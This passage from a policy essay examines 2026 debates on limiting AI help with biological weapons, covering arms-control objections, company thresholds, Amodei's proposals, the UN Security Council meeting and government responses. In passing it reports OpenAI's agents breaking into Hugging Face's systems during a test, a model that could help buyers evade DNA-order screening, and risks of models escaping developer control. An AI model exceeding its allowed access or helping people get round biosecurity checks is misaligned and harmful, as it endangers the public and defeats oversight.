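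American law is not moving quickly in this direction. Congress has passed no safety requirements for AI models, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Belfer. A June 2026 presidential order created a voluntary government review of new models that covers only cybersecurity. In March, the White House had proposed that Congress override many state AI laws, in a plan with no safeguards for biology. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would accept a single federal standard if it protected people at least as well as the laws of California and New York. Without one, overriding those laws would remove the only mandatory AI safety rules in the United States.

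### James Lewis's case against negotiating

An agreement that would work in theory may also be impossible to reach. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) argues that the conditions for successful arms control are missing.

Cold War agreements grew out of a fear that American and Soviet leaders shared. They remembered the Second World War, and the Cuban Missile Crisis convinced them that a nuclear war could follow. Lewis sees no similar shared view of AI. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seems to think it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear. An agreement without China would have limited value, but China might enter talks to hold back the United States. In earlier talks on conventional weapons, he writes, China was careful to propose thresholds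 that covered American weapons but not its own.

Each additional party also makes agreement less likely. Talks between two countries would be simplest, but Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to take part. Lewis would not begin talks at the UN or let company leaders participate as the equals of states.

Verification is also difficult because the same equipment can serve peaceful and military purposes. Negotiators once even considered restricting breweries. Remote inspection can lead to serious mistakes, as when the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. Finally, Lewis doubts that AI changes the case against using biological weapons, which are unpredictable, hard to deploy and may infect the attacker. AI can help someone design a more sophisticated weapon without removing these drawbacks.

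His political argument is the hardest to answer, and many supporters of red lines accept much of it. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines privately in London at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, they thought competition between the United States and China limited the prospects for new binding treaties. UN talks on autonomous weapons support the same conclusion. According to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Russia's opposition weakened the deal, and the talks ended in November 2026 with a plan to develop regulations by 2028 but no firm limits.

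Supporters reply that rivals have cooperated before. The Global Call's organisers point out that states negotiated the BWC and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. Jack Goldsmith, of the University of Technology Sydney, argues that China and the United States both have an interest in managing the biological risks of open-weight models. They may, but Lewis's objection is that their leaders do not yet see it that way. The organisers also cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller countries concluded without the largest military powers. That treaty is a weaker precedent for AI, because a country that bans mines can clear its own fields, but its citizens could still download a model released elsewhere.

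Several participants at the Athens Roundtable suggested avoiding new negotiations by applying the BWC to AI through court rulings. Lewis likewise asks how to supplement existing agreements such as the BWC. Building on the BWC looks more achievable than negotiating a new agreement, but it would probably only ban certain uses of AI, since the BWC doesn't limit what a commercial model may be able to do.

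Lewis's verification argument also applies mainly to a use ban, because inspectors would need to know what scientists were doing in their laboratories. Inspectors could check a capability limit by testing the model, but they would need access to it, and governments would need to know which developers to inspect. The Athens participants suggested making computing providers log large AI workloads, but warned that more efficient methods could let developers reach the same capabilities with much less computing power.

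Lewis's argument about use is the weakest of the four. He counts only attacks on a salad bar and a subway car as past uses, and omits Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. The risk of infecting its own side should restrain a government, but it may not restrain someone who wants mass death. The companies wrote their novice thresholds largely with such people in mind.

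### Company thresholds as prototypes

The companies' thresholds may still be useful as prototypes for later rules, and lawmakers in California and the EU have already built on the voluntary promises. The Athens participants thought that regulators could start by checking whether companies keep to their own limits, and that a future summit could build red lines on the Seoul commitments.

Critics worry about letting companies design the rules that will bind them. Sofi urges governments to act before the companies have built the whole system. Laws copied from company frameworks could have the same gaps. He notes, for example, that companies publish tests of whether a model could enable a pandemic but typically say little about chemical attacks. Enforcing each company's own promises would also punish companies that made strict, precise promises and spare those that kept them vague. The Athens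 participants proposed that governments set the acceptable level of risk and license independent certifiers to test models against it. A company that failed the tests could lose its right to operate.

The prototypes are also unfinished, since the companies have not agreed how much help is too much. Anthropic and OpenAI already treat their strongest models as having reached the novice threshold, so an international capability limit at that level would ban products they sell today unless it exempted models with adequate safeguards. With that exemption, the limit would largely turn the companies' present practice into law, except that someone other than the companies would decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

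## What company leaders asked of governments, January to December 2026

The heads of the three companies did not sign the Global Call, but they made their own requests of governments in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his in four essays and a speech to the UN Security Council, and his requests changed considerably over the year. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined him in some of them.

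### Amodei's requests, January to June

In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about". He argued that mass killing takes both motive and ability, which rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A model that could coach an average person through the work over weeks or months would give that ability to people who have the motive.

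Amodei thinks the best objection is that few would-be killers would try, because the work takes months of patience and the weapon may infect the person who makes it. He called this "very flimsy protection", because one person with the motive would be enough. He thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one over a few years. According to *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, Amodei told CBS in September that every morning he reads reports of people trying to develop biological weapons with Anthropic's models. These attempts are evidence against the view, which Lewis shares, that such weapons have little appeal, though they don't show that anyone would have succeeded.

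In January, Amodei argued for regulation on the grounds that companies could save money by dropping their safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. Some other companies also use classifiers, but nothing obliges them to continue. Amodei wanted lawmakers to require companies to disclose their safety practices first. Stricter rules could follow once the risks were clearer, and he thought the time for a law aimed at biological weapons "may be approaching soon".

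He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but thought biology might be an exception. "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks," he wrote.

By June Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating the most powerful models much as the United States regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for risks involving biological weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control and automated AI research. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block the model's release.

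This was the biggest change in his position all year, because it would take the final decision on release away from Anthropic. Most of the evidence that persuaded him came from cybersecurity, where an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage such systems could do. He said only that biological risks "may soon follow", adding in a footnote that severe ones may be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. If so, it would be a mistake to wait for equally clear evidence in biology, because that evidence might come from an actual attack.

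Amodei also wanted the law to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Parekh (2026) recounts that the government had no such law that June, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

Amodei proposed an international coalition of democracies that would coordinate their testing rules and work together to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. Members would share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries. Less friendly countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. To join, China would have to accept rules written by others, which makes the coalition a less promising route to a shared biological limit than the exception he allowed for in January.

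### The June letter on synthetic DNA

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis backed an open letter in June, along with many AI and biosecurity figures from the American left and right. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, they argued that the United States should require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders before filling them. AI may help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but that person still needs physical genetic material, and buying it is one of the few steps at which anyone can stop them.

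In January Amodei noted that no federal rule required gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders, and he cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. ChinaTalk says Washington has "half-promised to act".

The letter places the duty to screen on sellers of DNA and RNA and sets no limit on AI models. AI companies can easily support it because most of the burden would fall on another industry. It is still a good proposal. Screening works the same way whichever model the buyer used, so it would offer some protection against open-weight models that no company's threshold covers.

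Screening cannot replace safeguards on the models, as Amodei himself says. A model might also help a buyer get around the screening, and SecureBio found this weakness in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The call to slow down

In late July Amodei signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary.

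On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said slowing down had become necessary because AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. He listed bioterrorism among AI's risks, but neither reason concerned it.

His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
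- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The first step would help biological thresholds the most in the short run. Evaluators inside Anthropic could check whether the company keeps its commitments, including those on biology, and report what they find. This partly answers the complaint that companies judge their own evidence, although Anthropic would still set its own thresholds. The company committed to this step at once and had begun working with evaluators by November.

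The third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is for the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This goes further than the June essay because it has democracies approach authoritarian governments directly, but Amodei still wanted to deny China chips.

These two aims conflict because Beijing has less reason to trust a safety proposal from a country that is trying to keep it behind. A deal on bioterrorism may need less trust than most, because both governments would suffer from an attack by a third party.

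According to Parekh, Altman and Hassabis both publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down on the day he made it. That means Hassabis supports a slower pace as well as DNA screening, neither of which is a biological red line.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Eleven days later, Amodei took a biological proposal to the UN. France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists four briefers, none from Google DeepMind: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI; Altman; Amodei; and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face.

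Amodei told the UN Security Council by video that the two main dangers were misuse of AI, by bioterrorists or others, and models advancing beyond their developers' control. He asked the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. He also wanted countries to work out how to verify what models can do, and to agree on common standards for testing them for misuse and loss of control, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in the Associated Press report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

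Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Like Amodei, he said that countries had to set safeguards and should not let one company or country hold all the power. Borenstein and Peltz attribute the proposal on biological weapons to Amodei, and the remarks they quote from Altman are not about biology.

Amodei also promised to "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that every release is safe. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's written policy, which since February has not committed the company to pausing over a biological danger alone. Either the speech overstated the commitment or the policy understates it, and outsiders can hold the company only to the policy.

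Bengio asked for more than either executive did, calling for governments to license frontier AI. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, adding that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and that they can.

He is right that a company can slow down alone. Anthropic argued in February that doing so would achieve little if others carried on. That argument became weaker in September, after the heads of its main American rivals said they wanted to slow down too. The companies might still need the government's help, because some forms of coordination between them would be legally difficult, according to Amodei.

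### What the proposed ban would add to existing law

The BWC and Resolution 1540 already cover work on biological weapons, whether or not it uses AI, so a ban on using AI for that work would mostly repeat existing law.

| Case | BWC and Resolution 1540 | Ban on using AI for biological weapons | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state uses AI in a secret weapons programme | Forbidden to BWC members, but nobody inspects | Forbidden again | Helps only if it also covers the state's own models |
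| A lone attacker uses a commercial chatbot | A crime under national law | Still a crime | Could keep the model off the market |
| A company sells a model that gives novices significant help, and nobody has misused it | No rule on the model | No rule on the model | Forbidden if the help exceeds the limit |
| A developer releases such a model's weights without safeguards | No rule on the model | No rule on the model | Forbidden, though copies already made would remain |

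The last two cases are the ones that company thresholds are meant to deal with, and a simple use ban does not touch them.

The ban could still be useful if governments combined it with Amodei's other requests. Verification is the BWC's greatest weakness. Governments could at least learn from outside testing which models could help an attacker, though not what a state's scientists were doing in a secret laboratory.

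An agreement's effect would also depend heavily on its wording. In Stanciuc's account, Amodei wants a ban on *using* AI to make these weapons. Borenstein and Peltz describe an agreement on "not letting AI build biological weapons". A government that promised not to *let* this happen might have to regulate the developers in its territory, and would then need to decide how much help from a model is too much. Such an agreement could become a capability limit, while one about use alone probably would not.

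A ban that repeats the Biological Weapons Convention would also have some political value. Governments that already accept the convention would give up nothing by signing, so the ban might be a realistic first agreement between the United States and China. The danger is that they would then treat the problem as solved.

### Whether the companies would accept a limit on their own models

Amodei's June proposal comes closest to a capability limit that would bind the company proposing it. It would let a government stop Anthropic from releasing a model because of biological risk, regardless of Anthropic's own policy. That is a serious concession, and a much larger one than the ban he proposed at the UN.

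Amodei's proposal still falls short of a capability limit. The test is whether a model presents "unacceptable risks", so a very capable model with strong safeguards could pass. Amodei does not say how much biological help would be unacceptable. The government's power would apply to deployment, so a company could still build a dangerous model and keep it. The rule would also be national, although he wants allied countries to adopt compatible rules.

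There are good reasons to judge a model together with its safeguards. A limit on capability alone could keep useful models from vaccine researchers, even if the developer had made misuse very difficult. But somebody then has to assess how well the safeguards work, and attackers keep looking for ways around them. Safeguards offer much less protection for an open-weight model, so a limit on capability makes more sense there.

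Amodei has opposed at least one outright ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning artificial superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Asked about their bill on CBS, Amodei said a complete ban would mean never getting the medical breakthroughs AI could bring, according to 龙.

His latest proposals, in the November essay, follow the same approach, with five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without restraint), and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limits would restrict how AI companies do research, and a company could build a model that is very capable in biology without breaking them.

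Altman and Hassabis have backed DNA screening and a slower pace of AI development, and both have asked for more government involvement than the voluntary commitments of 2024 provided. A slower pace would give testers more time to find biological dangers before a release, but neither it nor DNA screening would stop a company from selling a model with a given level of biological skill.

### How governments answered

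At the Security Council meeting, the American government rejected new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to Borenstein and Peltz. His objection is to global institutions, so it need not rule out a narrow agreement between states. But verification and common testing standards would be hard to run without some shared body.

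The US government has been more willing to deal with China directly. Around President Trump's talks with Xi Jinping in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline could help the two governments respond if a model contributed to an attack or escaped its developer's control, but it would not commit either government to preventing such incidents.

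Parekh summed up the first reactions to the wider call to slow down as "Washington and Beijing pass". China clearly shares an interest in preventing bioterrorism, but this has not yet led to a common rule.

Britain gave the most supportive response. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Council that the companies were saying disaster prevention "cannot be left to them". "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added. He promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards.

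On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) named the plan the "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could include tests for biological risk, but none of the four headings is a ban on biological uses or a limit on biological capabilities. The G20 includes the United States and China, so Britain will need support from governments that have so far shown little interest in slowing down.

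American law may offer a quicker route, because Congress could require independent biological testing of all three companies' models without waiting for China or the UN. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may resist it (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).
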